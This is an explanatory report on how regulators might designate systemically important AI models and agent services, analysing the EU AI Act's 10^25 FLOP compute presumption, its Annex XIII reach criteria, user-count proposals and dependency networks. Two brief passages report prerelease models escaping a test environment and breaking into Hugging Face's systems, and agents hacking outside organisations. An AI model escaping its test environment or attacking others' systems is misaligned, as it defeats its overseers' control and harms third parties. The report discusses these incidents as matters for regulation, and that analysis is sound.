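# Designating systemically important AI models and agent infrastructure: training compute, reach and dependency networks

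## What it means to designate an AI model or service as systemically important

Designation is a decision, or a presumption written into law, that puts a model or a firm into a class with stricter duties than the rest of its market. The European Union's AI Act has such a class for general-purpose AI models, which perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into other firms' systems. It sorts them mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Financial regulators identify important institutions by how much damage their failure would do to everyone else. That approach is worth considering for AI too because of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks through other software. An agent depends on several separate firms and stops working if any one of them fails.

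### The parts of an agent

A letting agency that manages a few hundred flats might use an AI agent to handle repairs. When a tenant reports that the boiler has stopped, the agent has to find a heating engineer who covers the area, book a slot, pay the call-out fee and tell the tenant when to be at home. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The makers of seven advertise them for jobs like filling in forms, ordering and booking.

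The tenant's message goes first to the orchestrator, the software that assigns and routes the agent's work among models, tools and other agents. The orchestrator sends the message to a large language model, which returns a proposed next step, in this case looking up engineers. The model provider is the firm that offers the model to others, and it need not be the firm that developed it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of ties between AI organisations drawn from public documents, lists ByteDance as a user of OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI develops the models and Microsoft hosts them, so trouble at either firm could cut off ByteDance's access.

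A model cannot open an engineer's calendar by itself, so the orchestrator calls a tool server, a service that gives agents data or actions, such as search, payments or code execution. Many such calls follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that defines servers as "services that provide context and capabilities" and tools as functions for the model to execute. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support it. The repair agent needs at least three tools: a directory of engineers, a booking calendar and a payment service. After each call, the orchestrator returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Arranging one boiler repair may therefore take half a dozen round trips, any of which can fail.

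Some orchestrators, which engineers call gateways, route requests to many models. Google Cloud's *Overview of model routing* describes one that accepts prompts written for OpenAI's interface, converts them and forwards them to models on Google's agent platform. A gateway like this contains no language model that a regulator could test, but when it goes down, agents lose access to every model they reach through it.

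The cloud host sits underneath, running the software on its machines. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) divides control in much the same way for a pair of agents that check a company's financial compliance. The cloud provider runs the environment, the model provider controls the model, the tool providers run their own interfaces, and the application's owner supplies the code and the sensitive data. The paper is about security, but the division matters just as much for outages. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that the parties often cannot see or control what the others' components do, or see the whole chain. The letting agency knows which company bills it each month for the agent but may well not know whose model the agent runs on.

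### Why regulators designate

A regulator that tried to examine all of these firms would spend most of its budget on firms that pose little risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold makes economic sense because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each does so once or twice a year, and a rule aimed at those runs leaves everyone else alone. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticize how the AI Act defines systemic risk but accept that a threshold gives companies a bright line, lets an enforcement agency concentrate on the most likely sources of trouble, and can spare small firms a disproportionate burden.

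Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models) must also manage the risks those models pose. Only models can belong to this class. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Act divides responsibility among three roles: the provider of a model, the provider of an AI system that uses the model, and the deployer who uses the system. In the repair example, the agent's maker is a system provider and the letting agency is a deployer. The payment service may contain no AI, in which case it has none of these roles, even though the boiler can't be repaired without it.

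Systemic importance is a matter of degree, so designation requires a cut-off above which duties apply. Banking supervisors met this problem after the 2008 crisis, when the G20 asked how to identify systemically important institutions. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) was the reply, written by staff at the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. It recommends scoring institutions along a range and warns that drawing any sharp line between systemic and non-systemic would take considerable judgment. It also expects the assessment to vary with its purpose, which might be deciding whom to regulate at all, how closely to supervise a firm, or whom to help in a crisis. Anyone designating AI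 services must likewise score them and then choose a cut-off, which even a good score does not determine.

### Two questions under the word "systemic"

People who call an AI model systemic may be asking whether it can do something very dangerous, such as helping someone build a weapon (the capability question), or how much else stops or goes wrong when it fails (the dependence question). The two questions can have completely different answers for the same model, and the legal definitions in finance and in AI start from different questions.

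The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious consequences for the real economy and the internal market. It adds that all types of intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. Because the definition depends on harm to others, a bank does not have to be unusual or sophisticated to qualify. The IMF, BIS and FSB explain that firms do not address this harm unprompted because each institution manages its own risk and return, and has little reason to consider how its failure would harm the rest of the system.

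Their guidance gives three criteria for judging that cost. Size is the volume of services an institution provides. Substitutability is the extent to which others could provide the same services if it failed. Firms that clear and settle payments often have no immediate substitute. Interconnectedness is the chance that distress in one place causes distress in another. According to the guidance, institutions that are individually small can also matter as a group if they all get into trouble at once.

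The AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 3*, point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

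The Act starts from a model's capability, though the terms "reach" and "value chain" also give a little weight to how widely others depend on it. How much weight is a matter of legal interpretation. Hacker and colleagues think the emphasis on capability is a mistake. They argue that decades of research on systemic risk in finance looked at how parts interact, and that an older or smaller model can do widespread harm if enough institutions build on it. They also point to the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, which leaves out long outages at model providers and specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

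They are right that the Act's definition would miss an unremarkable model that half an industry relies on. But a regulator that considered only dependence would overlook dangerous models that nobody outside their developer uses yet, because they would score close to zero on a dependence ranking. In July 2026, OpenAI's prerelease models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers; Cen and colleagues found 35 documents about the incident. By contrast, the payment service in the repair example cannot plan an attack, but its failure could stop thousands of agents that have nothing else in common.

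When assessing dependence on a model, failure includes more than outages. Staufer and colleagues list service outages, price changes and safety regressions as ways a shared model could become a single point of failure. A model that keeps running but gives bad answers may do more harm than one that goes offline, because users don't switch away from it. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias, which would introduce the same error into hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

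Many services can also fail together without infecting one another if they all rely on the same model or component. This is a common exposure. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, analyse a fleet of agents built on one model. In their mathematics, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents join the fleet. The parameters are illustrative, so the result describes the structure of the problem but does not estimate its size. If the letting agency buys a second repair agent as a backup and both run on the same model, the backup won't help when that model fails. This could easily happen by accident, since nearly all the agents in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

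### A network with three nodes

Answering the dependence question takes a dependency network, a map of which services need which. Its nodes are services or firms. Its links run from the supplier to the user, the same direction in which a failure travels, so a supplier is "upstream" of its customers. Three nodes from the repair example are enough to show how it works:

model provider → repair agent → letting agency

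Each link has a weight, which is the share of its function that the user loses when the supplier fails completely. In an invented example, the link from the model provider to the repair agent weighs 0.9, because without a model the agent can only pass messages to a human inbox. The link from the agent to the letting agency weighs 0.5, because staff could still arrange half the repairs by telephone. If the agent's maker fails completely, the letting agency loses 0.5 of its function. If the model provider fails completely, the agent loses 0.9 of its function and, assuming losses pass on in proportion, the letting agency loses 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

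A centrality is any score of a node's importance based on its position in the network. The simplest one here counts direct customers, and gives the model provider and the agent's maker a score of one each. If we instead add up the function that others lose when each fails, and treat the two downstream services as worth the same, the model provider scores 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 and the agent's maker scores 0.5. DebtRank, a measure from finance, computes a similar sum on networks of any size. The assumption that losses pass on in proportion may not hold, because a real agency might absorb a small loss but stop working after a large one.

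The choice of score also changes the ranking in real data. Cen and colleagues mapped ties among 4,520 organisations. Google has the most ties, at 1,345, but the chip designer Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream, at 1,817 to Google's 1,773. Neither figure strictly measures dependence, because the links include partnerships and investments as well as supply, and their weights reflect how many relationships the documents reported. The search also began from 36 large model providers, so the map is densest around them.

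### Compute, reach and dependence

Designation can therefore rest on three measures. The first, training compute, measures what went into a model. Recital 111 calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations. Its main advantage is that the developer can know the figure before anyone outside has used the model, so a regulator can act before any harm occurs. But it doesn't measure how the model is used. Hacker and colleagues expect a test based on compute alone to miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and to include expensive models that society hardly relies on.

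Reach is the number of people or businesses that use a model. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses this measure to designate online platforms, with a threshold of 45 million monthly active recipients in the Union. Users of AI models are harder to count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends looking to the companies that host models, which can count downloads, queries or users, because the developer of a freely downloadable model may be unable to track where it went. Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to what happens to those users when the model fails. A few hundred firms whose payments run through a single tool server may have to stop work if it fails, whereas a million people who chat with a model for amusement can switch to another.

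A measure of dependence captures that difference, and it can be applied to a tool server, an orchestrator or a cloud host as readily as to a model. It requires data on who relies on whom, how heavily, and roughly how fast each user could replace the supplier. The Index suggests that ease of replacement varies. Nine of its 30 agents explicitly let customers choose among model providers, while HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, supports only OpenAI's models. An OpenAI outage could therefore affect two customers very differently even if they look identical in a user count. Nobody holds all the information needed to measure dependence. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) observes that firms building on the same handful of models each acquire a shared dependency that they cannot see from their own position or reduce with their own controls.

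## Applying the EU AI Act's training-compute test

Before training a large model, a company can work out whether the AI Act will treat it as a systemic-risk model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model belongs to that class if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computer chips perform. The Commission can also decide, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, to designate a model below that threshold.

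### From notice to decision

Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's text, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) explains how it interprets this duty. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

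Providers book computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns general abilities from a large body of data. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep a running count, because any later training, even after release, adds to the model's total.

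A notice this early has limited use. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will cross the compute threshold. The regulator can then prepare its staff and equipment, but it can't test the model because it hasn't been trained yet. The study therefore proposes adding a second notice after training and a third once the model is final.

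Article 52 requires providers to notify the European Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can set benchmarks for these capabilities, but until it does, it accepts that only two compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify. One is 10^25 FLOP, and the other is a related threshold for firms that heavily modify somebody else's model. An exceptionally efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore meet the legal definition without its provider having to report it. The Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

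A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue, in its notice to the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and the Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results and any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture and training data. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because it treats safeguards as part of managing the risk. Before rejecting a provider's case, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

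The duties apply from the time a model meets the condition, even while the provider contests the classification. If the challenge succeeds, the duties end only on the day the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the model later changes substantially.

The threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but the definition behind it depends on what the most advanced models can do, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models of late 2026 at about 10^27 FLOP. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used roughly an eightieth of that, so its provider would have a good case that the presumption no longer fits. The provider would still have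 to make that case and comply in the meantime.

Article 52 also allows reassessment, but only of models that the Commission has designated by decision under Annex XIII. Their providers can request it six months after the decision if they have objective, detailed and new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The article sets out no such procedure for a provider whose model exceeded the compute threshold and who failed to rebut the presumption, even though the most advanced models may since have far surpassed that model.

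The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. In early December 2026, its website did not appear to have one. Without the list, a firm that builds on a model can't look up whether the provider is subject to the stricter duties, and outsiders have to estimate which models qualify from what developers disclose about training.

### Estimating the compute

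The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Models called mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

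A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens falls just below the line:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

With 20 trillion tokens, the same model uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold, which it crosses at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The developer's choice of how much data to use, made before anyone knows how good the model will be, can thus decide whether the presumption applies. Erben and colleagues estimate that pre-training Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

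A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform just over 10^25 operations if they ran for 30 days at 40% of that speed.

In 23 pairs of estimates that Erben and colleagues compared, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that providers report both estimates and be judged on the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. If the hardware estimate for the 15-trillion-token model were 1.4 times higher than the first, at 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be about 1.1 × 10^25, and a model that had looked safely below the threshold would be above it. Erben and colleagues think errors of this size are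 tolerable because compute thresholds work on orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for a model at 4 × 10^25, but a provider close to the threshold could use its choice of method to determine its legal status.

### What else counts

The formula above covers only pre-training. Under Recital 111, the Act's total also includes the computation used for other activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

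Developers differ in how much compute they use after pre-training. For Llama 3 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. With the same split, the 15-trillion-token model's 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would be 80% of a total of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, again above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

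Much of this extra training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the ones that score well. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. The study's extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves reflected the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

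Erben and colleagues apply the same reasoning to synthetic data, which AI models generate for use in training, and reach the opposite result for much of it. In one common technique, a developer collects answers from several models, has another model score them, and trains its own model to prefer the better answers. Other developers could reuse the answers and scores, so Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce them and count the final training. Their rule is narrower than Recital 111, which mentions synthetic data generation without any exception for reusable data. A provider near the threshold that relied on their rule could fail to submit a notification that the Commission thinks was required.

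Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so counting only the smaller model's training understates the compute used to produce it. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines add the compute of the original model to that of the distilled copy. If the same count applies at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a copy that took 10^24 FLOP to distil from a parent trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a total of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider couldn't avoid the presumption by making the model smaller.

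The test is much more lenient for firms that adapt someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a firm becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than it takes to train many models from scratch.

### Why compute, and why 10^25

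Although training compute can be counted in many ways, Erben and colleagues defend it as the best measure available before release. Outsiders can check it against hardware use without seeing the company's secrets. It also tracks cost, so the rules fall mostly on wealthy firms. Compute gives some indication of capability too. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs were generally better at predicting text.

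That relationship is weaker for the abilities that worry regulators, such as helping to build a weapon or break into a computer. Compute gives some indication of average performance across many tasks, but the study finds it unreliable for any particular task. A small amount of extra training can also make a big difference. One model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68% with extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Newer models improve further by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a training total doesn't include that computation. Erben and colleagues also worry that any definition of the total will encourage developers to find techniques that fall outside it.

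The threshold arguably should fall over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. It arguably should rise because society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once dangerous, and because a regulator can assess only so many models. The choice depends on the threshold's purpose. Catching every model with a given dangerous ability requires lowering it repeatedly. Erben and colleagues want to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommend raising it to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 includes too many earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

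Even the higher threshold would soon be out of date. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about eighteen months and a hundredfold in about three years. That hundredfold growth roughly matches the gap between a threshold set in 2023 and leading models near 10^27 in 2026. The study suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. In late 2026, that rule would also give 10^26.

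Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the threshold.

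Public counts of models are more certain at a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs. Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might exceed it. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so systemic-risk models come from this group.

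Each model in the stricter class needs attention from the European Commission's small AI Office. The title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* indicates that only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. If tens of models qualify, that is about one person per model, or fewer. The case for a higher compute threshold therefore rests at least as much on staffing as on science, and it would weaken if the Commission hired more people or examined the less advanced models only lightly.

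### The dispute in the United States

The same number caused a dispute in Washington in October 2026, when a draft AI safety bill by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reached the press. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft put Anthropic's published policy framework into legislative language, and that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices.

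The draft bill classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that he added on 30 November that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers, which would give the large laboratories an advantage.

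The 10,000 chips in the hardware example run for 7.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a hobbyist could not. A run of 10^26 would cost about ten times as much. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, so Sacks is right that a fixed threshold reaches smaller firms over time. How much it would hurt them also depends on the duties it triggers. A short report costs a start-up little, but a full programme of model evaluations could cost it a lot.

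California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, sets a higher threshold than the EU. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would face the presumption of systemic risk in Europe but fall outside the Californian law. The revenue test addresses Sacks's objection more directly than a higher compute threshold would, because it exempts small firms from the heavier duties whatever they train. However, that exemption also applies to a small firm with a dangerous model.

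The two laws also differ in how they treat the companies they cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Enforcement since August 2026

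The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

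The European Commission says it still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a provider discuss how to improve the provider's practices. It keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Even so, within weeks it used one of those powers, the formal request for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties, so the AI Office must have at least a working idea of who they are, whether or not it has published a list.

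In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A compute test can identify such a model early, since the provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but it doesn't settle which duties apply before release.

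Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their use of compute. This matters because the procedure begins with the provider's own estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest several checks. A regulator could compare the hardware figure with the parameter figure, and investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. Employees could report a false declaration, and the AI Office has since opened a whistleblower channel. Cloud companies hold records that could show the size of a training run on their machines, but Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand those records.

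## Applying the Act's reach criteria, and how far its wording lets dependence count

Under Article 51(1)(b), the European Commission can place a model below the compute threshold in the stricter class if it finds that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The Act provides no other way to designate a model based on its number of users, so any argument for designation based on dependence must also use this route.

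### The seven criteria

In the European Union's text, Annex XIII lists:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- (e) benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
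- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The first five criteria describe the model, and only the last two describe its use. Criterion (e) matters for agents, and the European Commission's general FAQ notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated. But the criterion covers what the model can do with its tools, not how many businesses would stop work without them.

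Under criterion (f), the Act presumes a high impact once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the Union. This presumption is much weaker than the one for compute, which puts a model in the systemic-risk class unless its provider can show otherwise. At 10,000 business users, the Commission may presume only that one of seven criteria points towards designation, and under Recital 111 its decision should still rest on an overall assessment of all seven. The Commission also has to find out the number of users itself, because Article 52 requires providers to notify it only about high-impact capabilities.

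It also has to decide which businesses to count. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use, so the 10,000 could include businesses that have access to a model but never use it. A minor general-purpose model added to a cloud catalogue open to 50,000 European business accounts might pass the threshold on its first day. The word "registered" seems to exclude a firm that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines without opening an account. The annex also doesn't specify whether a business must have registered with the developer or could have registered with any company that resells access.

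Criterion (g) is vaguer still, because it has no threshold or time period and, unlike (f), doesn't mention the Union. Ten million end-users presumably weigh more than one million, but the annex doesn't indicate how much more.

### User thresholds in neighbouring laws

The EU already designates digital services by counting users. The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", large firms whose platforms stand between businesses and their customers. Its criteria include the firm's financial size and a platform service with at least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union. The AI Act also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but the Digital Markets Act counts only active ones, so a company that opened an account two years ago and never came back would count only under the AI Act.

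The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users already covers one AI service. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT, whose declared user count meets the threshold, was now a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors, elections and fundamental rights.

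| Rule | What it singles out | Whom it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | A firm, for a particular platform service | Active end-users and active business users in the EU | 45 million a month and 10,000 a year |
| Digital Services Act | An online platform or search engine | Average monthly active users in the EU | 45 million |
| AI Act, Annex XIII(f) | A model | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 |
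| AI Act, Annex XIII(g) | A model | Registered end-users | None |

ChatGPT's designation covers the service, but the models behind it also reach businesses through OpenAI's programming interface and Microsoft's cloud. Those businesses don't use ChatGPT, so they don't count toward its 45 million users. Hacker and colleagues say the Digital Services Act deals with risks that spread horizontally among a platform's users, while the AI Act deals with risks that spread vertically, from a model into the products other firms build on it. On that description, the AI Act is better suited to a dependence test, although its user count is less developed.

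### A proposal for counting people

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to do the counting. It focuses on harm through influence. A chat assistant affects which information its users see and how that information is framed, so a slight political or cultural slant that hardly matters in one conversation could shift opinion across millions of users. Even a model that isn't advanced could do this. Röttger and colleagues consider such harm less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but almost certainly already happening.

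They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. A person typing into a chatbot counts, and so does a developer who calls the model from a program.

The firm hosting the model would count its users, whether or not it developed the model. For a website or app, the host would count registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests that month. If the service doesn't require an account, the host would count internet addresses instead, which is slightly less accurate because one person may use several. For a programming interface (API), it would count the users whose accounts made more than the set number of requests. That number should be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

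Röttger and colleagues considered easier sources and rejected them. Downloads, search traffic and news coverage give some idea of a model's popularity, but they can't show how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys fail because the Act regulates models, and most people who know they use ChatGPT couldn't name the model version that answered them.

The proposal needs two thresholds. The first determines which hosts must report. A host would add up the users of all its general-purpose models, and if the total passed a figure probably in the thousands, it would send the regulator a monthly spreadsheet with a line for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect this requirement to cover hundreds of hosts. A host would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below the threshold.

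The second threshold applies to models. The regulator would add up every host's user figures for the same model and compare the total with the threshold, which Röttger and colleagues expect to be in the millions. If a model crossed it, reach would become a relevant factor in the Commission's assessment, alongside capability and the other criteria. Nobody yet knows how users are spread across models and hosts, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

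A trigger in the millions is far above 10,000 business users, but the first figure counts people and the second counts firms. The proposal has no legal force, and it leaves open whether the Act lets the Commission demand these reports. That is a difficulty because Article 3 defines a provider as a firm that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A cloud company that hosts somebody else's model may not meet this definition, even though it holds the numbers the reports would need.

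### Who drops out of the count

Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an article that a model wrote or having a model sort one's email. Including it would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model, so the measure would no longer distinguish between models. The exclusion also leaves out people subject to automated decisions. If a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, the loan officers who consult it count as users, but the applicants it rejects do not.

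They also set aside use in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, which they treat as a separate conception of reach. If 300 ambulance dispatchers rely on a model to decide which crew goes where, its reach by their count is 300, however many patients are waiting. This boundary is defensible for a study of bias in mass-market chatbots, but it excludes the cases that matter most to anyone interested in dependence.

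Intermediaries cause a different problem. Suppose a developer sells its model only through three orchestrators, each serving 5,000 firms in the Union. If criterion (f) counts only businesses registered with the developer, the model has three business users, far short of the 10,000 needed for the presumption. If the criterion also counts businesses registered with the orchestrators, the total could be as high as 15,000. But some firms will use more than one orchestrator, and if all three serve the same firms, there are only 5,000 of them and the model falls short again. A regulator would therefore need to know who each orchestrator's customers are, as well as how many it has.

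The proposal's interface reports would help a lot here, because each orchestrator makes the model available to others and so would have to report. If every firm has 20 employees who type requests into the orchestrator's website, and no firm appears twice, the regulator would see 300,000 people where the developer's records show three customers. Röttger and colleagues combined API and interface figures for this purpose, and the few accounts counted twice hardly matter.

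Even so, 300,000 users is well below a trigger in the millions, which a horoscope app with three million users would pass. The reports would also miss a market made up of small intermediaries. If 150 orchestrators served 100 firms each, the same 15,000 firms would depend on the model, but each orchestrator would have only 2,000 users. With a reporting threshold of 5,000 users and no other models on offer, none of them would report.

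Reach is harder to measure when agents work unattended. When a tenant writes to the letting agency's repair agent about a broken boiler, the tenant counts because they have given the model an input through the agent. If a sensor in the boiler reports the fault instead, the agent can find an engineer, book the visit and pay the fee without input from any person, so no interface report records one.

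That leaves the count of API users. If all 15,000 firms connect their agents through accounts on the orchestrators' APIs, the reported counts total 15,003, including the orchestrators' own three accounts with the developer, however many agents each firm runs. If the firms instead buy a finished agent that the orchestrator runs for them, with no separate API account and no person using it directly, the count falls back to three.

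Counting requests would capture the agents' activity, but Röttger and colleagues decided against it because a single user may make many requests. Request counts also measure dependence poorly, since an agent may call a model a hundred times to tidy a folder and only once to approve a payment. A proper fix requires data on which firms rely on the model and how much of their work stops without it.

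### Could the Commission designate for dependence today?

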